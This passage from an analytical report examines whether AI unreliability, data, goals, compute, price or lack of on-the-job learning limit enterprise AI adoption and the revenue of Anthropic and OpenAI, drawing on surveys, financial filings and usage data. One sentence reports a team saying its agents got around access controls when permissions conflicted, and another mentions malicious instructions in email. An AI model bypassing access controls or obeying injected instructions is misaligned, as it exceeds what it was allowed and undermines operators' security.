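Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job, and most surveys of obstacles question executives. The communications company Sinch (2026) found that 60% of executives were confident that their AI programmes were succeeding, but only 43% of the teams delivering them agreed.

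Surveys of individuals don't help much in explaining why enterprise deployments stall. Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's global survey, but people often worry about products they continue to use. Pew Research Center (2026) found both a lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy among Americans who don't use chatbots.

Broader research cites unreliability as one of several reasons deployments stall. S&P Global (2025) named skills shortages, a lack of targeted uses, rejection by users and poor accuracy as the core challenges for companies that were struggling with AI. The Sociable reports that 42% of companies in S&P's 2025 survey had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. Su and colleagues found in practitioners' talks that early deployments were unstable and hard to integrate, and that several ideas for agents failed because they didn't fit a business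 need. None of this work estimates how many projects each problem stopped.

### Why most firms do not use AI

Government surveys have large, representative samples, and the agencies that run them have nothing to sell. But the surveys mostly cover firms that have not started using AI, and reliability seems to matter little to those firms.

In the United States, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function in the winter of 2025–26, according to the Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). More than half of all firms had no plans to use it in the next six months. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, gives the reasons in one state whose results closely track the nation's:

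| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | about 22% |
| Privacy or security | about 22% |
| Cost | about 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | about 6% |

The first version of the Census questionnaire also let firms answer that the technology was not mature enough or had not met expectations. The bureau kept most of the original questions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025). If those answers were still on the list, neither can have attracted more than about 22% of these firms, because no reason other than "not applicable" drew a larger share. "Not applicable" is vague, since it could describe a roofing company with no use for a chatbot or a firm whose owner tried one and was unimpressed.

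European figures look quite different, mainly because they describe different firms. In 2025, 70% of firms that had considered AI cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about data protection, while only 18% said AI was not useful. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, points out that only 11% of firms had considered AI. Those citing a lack of expertise were therefore less than 8% of all firms.

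The European questionnaire also gives firms few ways to report unreliability. Spain's statistics office, INE, lists answers that include cost, expertise, incompatible systems, poor data, privacy and legal uncertainty. A law firm that rejected a model for inventing citations would probably have ticked "legal uncertainty" or "not useful". This is part of the reason unreliability features so little in these results.

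Adoption itself hasn't stalled either. In late 2025, just over 20% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. But the depth of use remains limited. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with workers' tasks.

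These surveys count firms, most of which are small, so they are a poor guide to spending. In a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) reports that about 18% of firms use AI, but cites another survey in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Most large employers have already started using AI, and their reasons for not expanding its use matter more to AI developers than small firms' reasons for not adopting it.

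### Withdrawn agents

Among companies that have gone further, two recent surveys seem to show that trust in agents is falling. Both are weaker than they look.

In a Sinch survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch (Digital Journal, *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 2026). The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by hallucinations or brand damage. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong.

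A company counts towards the 74% if it withdrew one agent, even if it runs many others successfully. If each agent had a 20% chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, since 1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74. The figure is therefore compatible with four out of five agents staying in service. Because 62% of respondents had agents in production, at least 36% had withdrawn one and were still running others.

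The same arithmetic may explain why companies with the most mature governance had a higher withdrawal rate, 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, said that these companies notice failures sooner, which is plausible, but they may simply run more agents. If each company ran eight agents, with the same 20% risk per agent, 83% of companies would have withdrawn at least one.

Digital Journal also reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than governance or spending did. Sinch sells communications infrastructure.

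Two days later, *AI Rollback* (2026) covered a survey by CambrianEdge.ai in which only 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. The reasons were quality failures and trouble with adoption. The gap between 18% and 74% is probably mostly due to differences in the surveys' questions and samples. Sinch asked large companies about customer-facing agents, whose mistakes are public, whereas CambrianEdge.ai asked about AI initiatives in general.

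VentureBeat asked companies that use autonomous agents whether they let them make certain changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure includes 32% that already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

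Both samples were self-selected, and August's had only 140 people, with a higher proportion of final purchasing decision-makers. Plumb notes that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the change in respondents does not explain the whole decline. That comparison does not account for other differences between the two samples.

Other answers suggest that the groups differed. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is faster than companies usually change their software. A sudden loss of trust should also have raised the share that expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment, but that share went from 31% to 30%. Some of the fall may be real, but two surveys a month apart cannot establish a trend.

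A less prominent result from August is more useful because it explains why a company might keep human reviewers even when an agent's test results look good. Of the companies that test AI features before launch, 61% had at least one feature in the past year that passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Like the earlier figure, this is a count of companies, so it doesn't measure how often features fail.

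### Is it the data or the model?

One failure can lead people to report three different obstacles. Suppose a company's database has two price lists, one out of date, and its agent quotes the old price. The data team calls this a data problem, and the customer calls the agent unreliable. The company may then require a person to approve every quote, and a manager who later fills in a survey reports that governance is slowing AI down.

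This makes it hard to take the surveys' categories at face value. *'The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that attributes distrust of agents to data, but whether bad data stops an agent depends partly on the model. When agents in the simulated computer-parts shop missed a brand because of its spelling, an auditor could fairly have blamed the database, yet a better model removed the problem. If the shop had never recorded its stock, no model could have made up for the missing data.

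Governance can be a response to unreliability or a separate obstacle. If a company added an approval step because its agent made mistakes, it could drop the step once the mistakes became rare enough, but it would have to keep any step that the law requires. Similarly, a model that ignored malicious instructions in an email would need fewer security restrictions, but the company would still have to fix any conflicting permissions. One team told Pan and colleagues that its agents could get around access controls when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

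Of the rival causes, unclear goals are the most independent of unreliability, since a better model would not settle what a company wants. In a survey covered by Hale (2026) in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. The two problems still overlap somewhat, because a company that has not decided what counts as success cannot measure how often its agent fails. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 15 of them had no set of test tasks with known answers.

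The cleanest test would be to give the same company a more reliable model, change nothing else, and see whether the project goes ahead. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large group of companies. Without it, we can still ask where projects should stall under each explanation:

| Main cause | Where projects should stall | What a more reliable model would change |
|---|---|---|
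| Unreliable models | In live use, with short tasks and constant checks | Longer tasks and fewer checks |
| Poor data and old systems | Between pilot and launch | Little, unless the model can work around the faults |
| Unclear goals | When managers ask what the project achieved | Nothing |
| Security and governance | At the approval stage, especially in regulated industries | Only the controls that companies added because of errors |
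| No use for AI | Before the project starts | Nothing |

The restrictions on deployed agents match the first row well. Poor data alone would not lead a company to stop an agent every few steps, and a company with unclear goals would be unlikely to design a fixed sequence of tasks. The teams in these interviews knew what they wanted and had connected their agents to their systems, but still did not trust the agents to work alone.

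Regulation does not seem to be a general barrier to using AI. Finance is heavily regulated, yet it was among the leading industries in Pan and colleagues' sample, though it may be over-represented because an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, helped with the study. The Census Bureau also found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use AI. Regulation may still limit what these firms let AI do.

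Two explanations fit the wide use of general chatbots equally well. One is that they need little connection to company data, which suggests that integration holds back the more specialised tools. The other is that a person reads each answer before acting on it, which makes an unreliable model tolerable.

### How much of the stall does unreliability explain?

A stalled project can also have several obstacles, so the share of stalled projects with a given obstacle can overstate how many would succeed if only that obstacle were removed. For example, if every project needed a reliable enough model, usable data, a clear goal and approval from the security team, and each were in place 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 24% of projects would succeed. An unreliable model would be present in 39% of the stalled projects but would be the only obstacle in 14%.

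Suppose unreliability and three other obstacles each independently block 30% of enterprise AI projects. If managers of stalled projects could select every obstacle that applied, 39% would select unreliability. Making the model perfectly reliable would rescue only the 14% of stalled projects that face no other obstacle. That would still raise the share of all projects that succeed from 24% to 34%, an increase of more than two fifths. Removing any one of the other three obstacles would have the same effect, so all four would limit deployment at the same time.

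The example suggests how to read the evidence, although real obstacles differ in size and depend on one another. Among companies that already run agents, unreliability is probably the largest reason the agents do so little alone. The ranking by 29 builders is too small and too broad to prove this, but the short tasks, read-only access and human reviewers all support it. Companies that use agents this way pay for both the model and the review.

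Unreliability is one of several reasons pilots never reach production, and probably not the main one in most cases. Companies complain about data, integration and goals too often, and in too many kinds of study, for all of these complaints to really be about unreliability. Unreliability explains very little about why other firms have never tried AI. Most of them see no use for AI, and some lack people who could introduce it.

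## What does the revenue record say about the constraint?

Revenue is a better guide than surveys of firms to what limits AI developers' income, because it weights customers by what they spend. Revenue has grown extremely fast even though companies have kept most of their agents on short, supervised jobs, so unreliability hasn't stopped businesses from paying for AI. It is harder to tell whether they would pay much more for reliable models.

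### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

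Most of the table's figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The figure for late 2025 is an estimate based on two others. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a 1,300% rise in first-half revenue.

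| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | about $2 billion | roughly 50% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | roughly 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth seems to have returned to its late-2025 pace in the third quarter, after two exceptional quarters. It also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

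Much of the growth came from customers who increased their spending. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which by the usual definition means that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Many customers could have stopped paying almost at once. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

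OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come mostly from leaks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", and that its annualised enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Both accounts can be true, because the third quarter ended just before the two flat months.

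The reports partly attribute OpenAI's flat revenue to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so its reception cannot explain why revenue was flat in October. Neither can a billing mistake that undercharged most GPT-6.2 users after the launch (Ammon News, *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*). Insiders also said that customers had not increased their spending (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

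A plateau at one company is also weak evidence of what limits the whole industry. Forlini cites OpenRouter data showing that Google's latest model is gaining market share. If a customer moves from OpenAI to Google, OpenAI loses revenue, but the customer may spend as much on AI as before.

### Run rates and partner sales

Annualised revenue, or *run rate*, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It describes a fast-growing company better than last year's accounts do, but one unusual month can distort it.

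Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic calculates the run rate by adding 13 times its usage fees for the latest 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Annualising the third quarter's actual revenue gives a lower figure, $68 billion, mostly because revenue was rising, so the latest month was well above the quarter's average.

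October's increase was about 14%. Three months at that rate would compound to about 48%, almost exactly the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's growth had therefore not slowed further by the end of October, though the company warned that it would, perhaps sharply.

OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. Landymore describes a run-rate method that combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage.

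The two companies also count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting, with the same profit either way. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that Anthropic uses the gross method, that OpenAI uses the net method for some partner sales, and that both comply with accounting rules.

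This is why news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October. Mills explains that the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the companies. By that method, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion at the end of September and Anthropic's was about $71 billion. Part of the gap between $50 billion and $81 billion is therefore due to different accounting methods.

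### Is revenue concentrated where mistakes are easy to catch?

If unreliability is the main constraint, customers should spend the most on AI for work whose errors they can catch easily. Programming is the obvious example, because a programmer can run the code, test it automatically, and restore the old version if the new one fails.

Programming seems to be a very large part of Anthropic's business, though figures for revenue by task are patchy. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put the run rate of Claude Code, its programming agent, at over $2.5 billion out of a total of $14 billion, or about 18%. That excludes coding products that other companies build on Claude. 程 reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, and that some investors believe they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If the investors are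 right, two coding tools provided nearly a quarter of that year's revenue.

Usage data show the same pattern. Anthropic found in its September 2025 Economic Index report that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 36% of conversations in its own app and 44% of use by businesses that connect their software to Claude.

By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that only 4.2% of messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts were about programming. Most people wanted practical advice, information or help with writing. They read the answers before acting on them, which also fits the prediction. But it would fit almost any explanation, because OpenAI designed ChatGPT's answers for people to read.

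One of Anthropic's findings fits less well with the view that unreliability is the main limit. Businesses that connected their software to Claude handed over whole tasks in 77% of the sampled cases, compared with about half for people using the app. Someone may still have checked the results, but these businesses were not supervising the model step by step.

Customers adopt new models quickly, which is indirect evidence that they can tolerate mistakes. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A company that lets a model work unchecked on expensive tasks has good reason to stay on a version it has tested, since it might need well over a thousand trials to trust a new one. Most revenue therefore probably comes from work that someone checks or where errors do little harm. Some customers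 may also have switched only because their software defaulted to the newest model.

Coding would probably lead in revenue even if customers didn't care about reliability, because models are especially good at it. Tests help customers catch errors in code, but AI developers can also use them to train models by rewarding code that passes. Programmers are also expensive and used to trying new tools, and they work in text files that an agent can open without a long integration project. Coding agents also read and write far more text than a chatbot does in a typical conversation, which increases coding's share of revenue when customers pay by usage.

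Comparing coding with legal research would remove some of these differences. Lawyers are also expensive and work mostly in text, but checking a legal argument takes far longer than running a test. If AI developers earned much less from legal research than from coding, relative to what employers spend on each, differences in pay or file formats could not easily explain the gap, but the time needed to check the work could. However, models might instead be worse at law, because AI developers have no automatic test for legal arguments either.

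### Is computing capacity the limit?

A developer can sell only as much as its servers can produce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a developer short of capacity can limit usage, make new customers wait, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere.

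Anthropic has done at least two of these. It set usage limits, and in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year deals. Its computing and infrastructure costs totaled $9.9 billion that quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

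These percentages imply that the bill rose by nearly 80% in one quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. Higher prices account for some of the increase in the bill, and some of the extra capacity went to research. Still, if a shortage of servers had been the main constraint on sales, revenue growth should have sped up when Anthropic acquired so many more. Instead, growth was fastest in the second quarter, when customers were complaining about limits, and slowed in the third.

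Anthropic could also have moved some of its computing capacity from research to serving customers. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, far less than it spent on computing for research and development. It earned nearly $7 for each dollar of that $2.4 billion. At anything close to that return, a company turning away a lot of business would have a strong reason to make the move. It might still refuse, because today's research produces next year's models, but then the shortage would be partly its own choice.

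Anthropic's prices support the same conclusion. It cut prices when it introduced new models and gave discounts to customers who signed contracts, and a company that can't meet demand doesn't usually do that. Anthropic probably lost some sales in the spring because of the shortage, but by the third quarter the shortage seems to have reduced its profits more than its revenue.

Reliability would still affect revenue even if a shortage of computing capacity limited how much every developer could sell. A developer that can sell only a fixed number of tokens earns that number multiplied by the price, and customers would pay more per token for a model whose work needed less checking. Scarce capacity also makes some improvements in reliability more expensive. A service that runs every task five times and keeps an attempt that passes a test needs about five times the computing power.

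### Is it the price?

Price limits revenue only if a cut would increase usage enough to raise revenue. A 20% cut raises revenue only if usage grows by more than 25%.

Nolan reports from Anthropic's accounts that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. They therefore account for about five of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed. This calculation leaves out any usage that the lower prices attracted, so the true effect was probably smaller.

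The price of the model is a minor expense for many tasks, according to the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. In the cost model from earlier, halving the $2 price of a run saves the buyer $1. Raising accuracy by about two-thirds of a percentage point saves the same amount when a person reviews the work. In its 2025 report, Anthropic found that businesses tended to use Claude most for the more expensive tasks, and concluded that the model's capabilities mattered more to these customers than its cost.

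Price matters much more to heavy users of agents. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, which is more than most companies pay a programmer. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, customers pay list prices out of a department's budget.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that AI developers still partly subsidise usage and that buyers already struggle to work out the total cost of AI. If Forrester is right, prices could rise and become a tighter constraint than they have been so far.

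Price accounts for so little of Anthropic's slowdown that other explanations are needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to a "rough patch" in the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with their rivals. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. None of these explanations distinguishes unreliability from a lack of capability, since users may dislike a model because it can't do something, does it erratically, or ignores what they asked for.

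### Is the missing skill learning on the job?

Another explanation is that models don't learn from experience, as employees do. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that this was why companies found it hard to get humanlike work out of language models. He had tried them on jobs such as rewriting podcast transcripts and choosing clips, and found them passable. But a human editor who did equally well in the first week would learn his preferences and improve, whereas a model would start from the same point each time.

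Patel later put knowledge workers' annual wages at tens of trillions of dollars. Counted by Anthropic's method, the two developers' combined annualised revenue is about $150 billion, or 1.5% of even $10 trillion. A large missing ability could explain that gap, but unreliability, slow adoption or competition that keeps prices low would explain it equally well.

Coding's lead also fits Patel's explanation. A programming project contains much of what a newcomer needs to know, including the existing code, its tests and a record of past changes. An agent can read all of this at the start of each session, so it loses less by forgetting the last one. In a sales department, much of the equivalent knowledge exists only in people's heads. Anthropic likewise suggested in its 2025 report that a lack of access to the right information could hold back complex uses of AI more than the model's abilities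 do.

A model that can't learn often looks unreliable to customers. Suppose a company tells its agent on Monday that one supplier bills in euros, and on Tuesday the agent again treats that supplier's invoices as dollars. The company has to check every invoice from that supplier. Yet the agent would score high on a test of consistency, because it would make the same mistake on every run. The company needs either an agent that remembers corrections or software that supplies the missing fact every time, and greater consistency would provide neither.

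This may be why Challapally and colleagues heard so many complaints about tools that don't remember feedback, while Rabanser and colleagues emphasise inconsistency. With either problem, a business pays people to check and correct the work.

### What tests on real work leave open

Tests on realistic jobs should help separate missing abilities from inconsistency, but most give a single success rate. OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

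If these agents behave like the steady agent described earlier, they complete the same 46% of tasks every time and need new skills to do the rest. If they behave like the erratic one, with a 46% chance of success on each attempt at any task, they would succeed at least once in three attempts on 84% of tasks but all three times on only 10%, so they lack consistency. The agents may have improved since March either by learning new tasks or by becoming steadier on old ones.

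OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote code that serves models to users. This difference suggests that some kinds of work are harder for the agents.

Suppose an agent's work is split equally between two types of task with these success rates. It succeeds 52% of the time overall, so the variance of its results is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.250, while the average variance within each type is 0.177. Knowing the type of task therefore removes only about 29% of the uncertainty about whether the agent will succeed. The other 71% could come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same type, or from the agent succeeding at a task one day and failing at it the next.

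Researchers at OpenAI used thousands of dollars of AI a day even though the agents failed more often than they succeeded on tasks of a few hours. So unreliability doesn't prevent heavy use when users, like these researchers, can recognise bad work and don't pay for failed attempts themselves.

Benchmark scores also miss some of what customers care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the two models roughly tied on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet GPT-6.2 had a poor reception. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised how GPT-6.2 operates a computer. The benchmarks may be missing reliability, but they could also be missing style, speed or how well a model follows instructions.

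### Why the trends don't settle the question

Anthropic's revenue doubled about every 3.3 months from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months. The Princeton group found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases while overall reliability rose only a little. On these measures, revenue has grown much faster than either capability or reliability.

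Unreliability could be limiting revenue now even though revenue grew twelvefold without a large improvement in reliability. Anthropic may have grown by selling to customers who can tolerate errors, while customers who can't are still waiting. Small gains in reliability can also produce large jumps in revenue if they make a model reliable enough for many customers at once.

Under metered pricing, a gain in reliability might reduce revenue at first, even if it later persuaded customers to hand over far more work. If a customer repeats a task until it succeeds, a model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 99% of the time needs 1.01. At the same price per attempt, the better model brings in about 19% less revenue per completed task. Unless the developer raised its price, customers would have to give the model about 24% more tasks to make up the difference.

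There are also too few data points. Anthropic's revenue table has five quarters and four growth rates. With four observations, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual test. A formula with a constant and separate effects for capability, reliability, capacity and price has five numbers to adjust, so it could match five quarters of revenue exactly even if none of those factors had any effect. Several of these factors also change at the same time. A new model is usually more capable, more reliable and priced differently, and the developer's sales staff and server capacity may have grown since the last one.

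Cases in which only one factor changed would help more than additional years of revenue totals. OpenAI's billing mistake in November was nearly such a test for price. After fixing it, the company told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Ammon News. That means users had been charged at about 71% of the intended rate, a discount of nearly 30%. OpenAI could estimate how sensitive its customers are to price by comparing their usage before and after the correction.

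For reliability, the closest equivalent is the set of server faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. If those users later spent less than similar users who were unaffected, the difference would be a direct estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost to unreliability. The estimate would cover only a few weeks and one kind of fault, and only Anthropic has the records needed to calculate it.

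## Do customers pay for dependable and controllable models?

Companies can praise reliability without paying for it, so the useful evidence is what they buy. There is a reliability premium if customers switch to, or pay more for, a model that is more dependable but no more capable. The steady agent described earlier can do fewer tasks than the erratic one, but it does them every time. If buyers could choose either agent and paid more for the steady one, they would be paying the extra for dependability alone.

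Real products rarely allow such a clean comparison, but a few studies come close.

### What people offer to pay

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, not their bid, so people did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

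| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of the chance at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People paid more for a tool that failed less often, but the increase was much smaller than the added value. Cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% raised the tool's expected value by $0.20 but the average bid by only about $0.06. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool. A failure also cost them no more than the price they had paid, whereas a business can lose far more than the price of a model run.

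The experiment also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. The average bid was $0.23 when it failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 when it failed on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because those failures are more surprising. They suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. The experiment did not isolate a reliability premium, because it did not compare tools with the same failure rate but different consistency.

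Trust in AI seems to affect whether people will pay for it more than it affects how much they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different areas of life. The median monthly offer ranged from $2 for emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. Each one-unit increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of offering a monthly fee by 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Among people willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. If businesses behave the same way, a more dependable model would attract new customers, but the developer could not charge each customer more.

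*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked paying chatbot users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 43.5% said they would stay on the same plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would leave for a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools. Even if everyone who planned to downgrade paid the full new price, revenue from the 69 subscribers would fall by nearly a fifth. Claude's subscribers gave similar answers, with 44.4% keeping their plan, so Anthropic's reputation for safety did not seem to make them more loyal. But only 18 Claude subscribers took part, and people who say they would cancel a subscription often keep it.

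### What usage records show

Records of actual use avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmarks. Yet open models handled only about 25% to 45% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. Many customers therefore paid more than seven times as much for something the index didn't measure.

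Reliability may explain part of the price gap. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in capability, or that users may worry about open models' reputation, privacy or customer support. They had no measure of how consistently the models worked, so the gap is better read as a rough upper limit on what these customers paid for reliability than as an estimate.

In late 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings but only $0.16 for legal work. We would expect the reverse if customers paid most where mistakes are expensive. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and large law firms probably buy their AI elsewhere.

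Comparing companies that host the same open model holds capability nearly fixed. When a host raised its price by 1%, its usage fell by about 1.1%, while a 1% longer wait for the first word went with a fall of only about 0.1%. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so these figures understate how much users care about service. The study didn't measure whether a host's answers were right. OpenRouter publishes accuracy scores for some hosts, and combining them with the hosts' prices and usage would come close to the ideal test of whether customers pay for dependability.

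*State of AI* (2026), a study based on OpenRouter's data, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concluded that closed models keep their pricing power where the stakes are high. But the study compared different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model, they estimated a response to price about twice as large as when they ignored differences between models.

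Customers also switch models soon after new releases. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed that February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models fell little. Anthropic's customers stayed with the company but moved on from the version they had tested. Some kept using 3.7 Sonnet after the next version came out, perhaps because their software depended on its behaviour.

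Programmers on OpenRouter stayed loyal to Anthropic's models only until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model. In mid-2025, closed models handled between 55% and 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, depending on the estimate. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), though their total usage was still growing.

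Spending probably shifted less than token use did. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of tokens would still receive about 70% of spending. But a great deal of work on OpenRouter moved to cheaper models within a year, though customers who had been paying for dependability should have been slow to switch.

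### Contracts that put a price on failure

Some suppliers now charge only when their AI succeeds, so their income depends on its success rate. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges businesses $1.50 for each customer query its AI resolves if they buy resolutions in advance, and $2 otherwise. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Zendesk charges only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI check confirms that the problem was solved. If the AI passes the customer to a person, Zendesk charges nothing.

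Its rival Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its agent, Fin. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at first. Fin resolved about 35% of conversations at that time, so each conversation cost about $0.42, whether or not Fin resolved it. The table shows the results for 10,000 conversations if that cost stays the same.

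| Resolution rate | Income | Running cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,475 | $4,235 | −$1,760 |
| 35% | $3,465 | $4,235 | −$770 |
| 50% | $4,950 | $4,235 | $715 |
| 65% | $6,435 | $4,235 | $2,200 |
| 80% | $7,920 | $4,235 | $3,685 |

Intercom breaks even at a resolution rate of about 43%, and each further percentage point adds $99 of profit. Fin's rate later rose to about 65%, which would have turned the loss into a profit even without cheaper computing. Stripe, Intercom's payments provider, quoted an Intercom executive as saying that the whole company now concentrated on raising the resolution rate.

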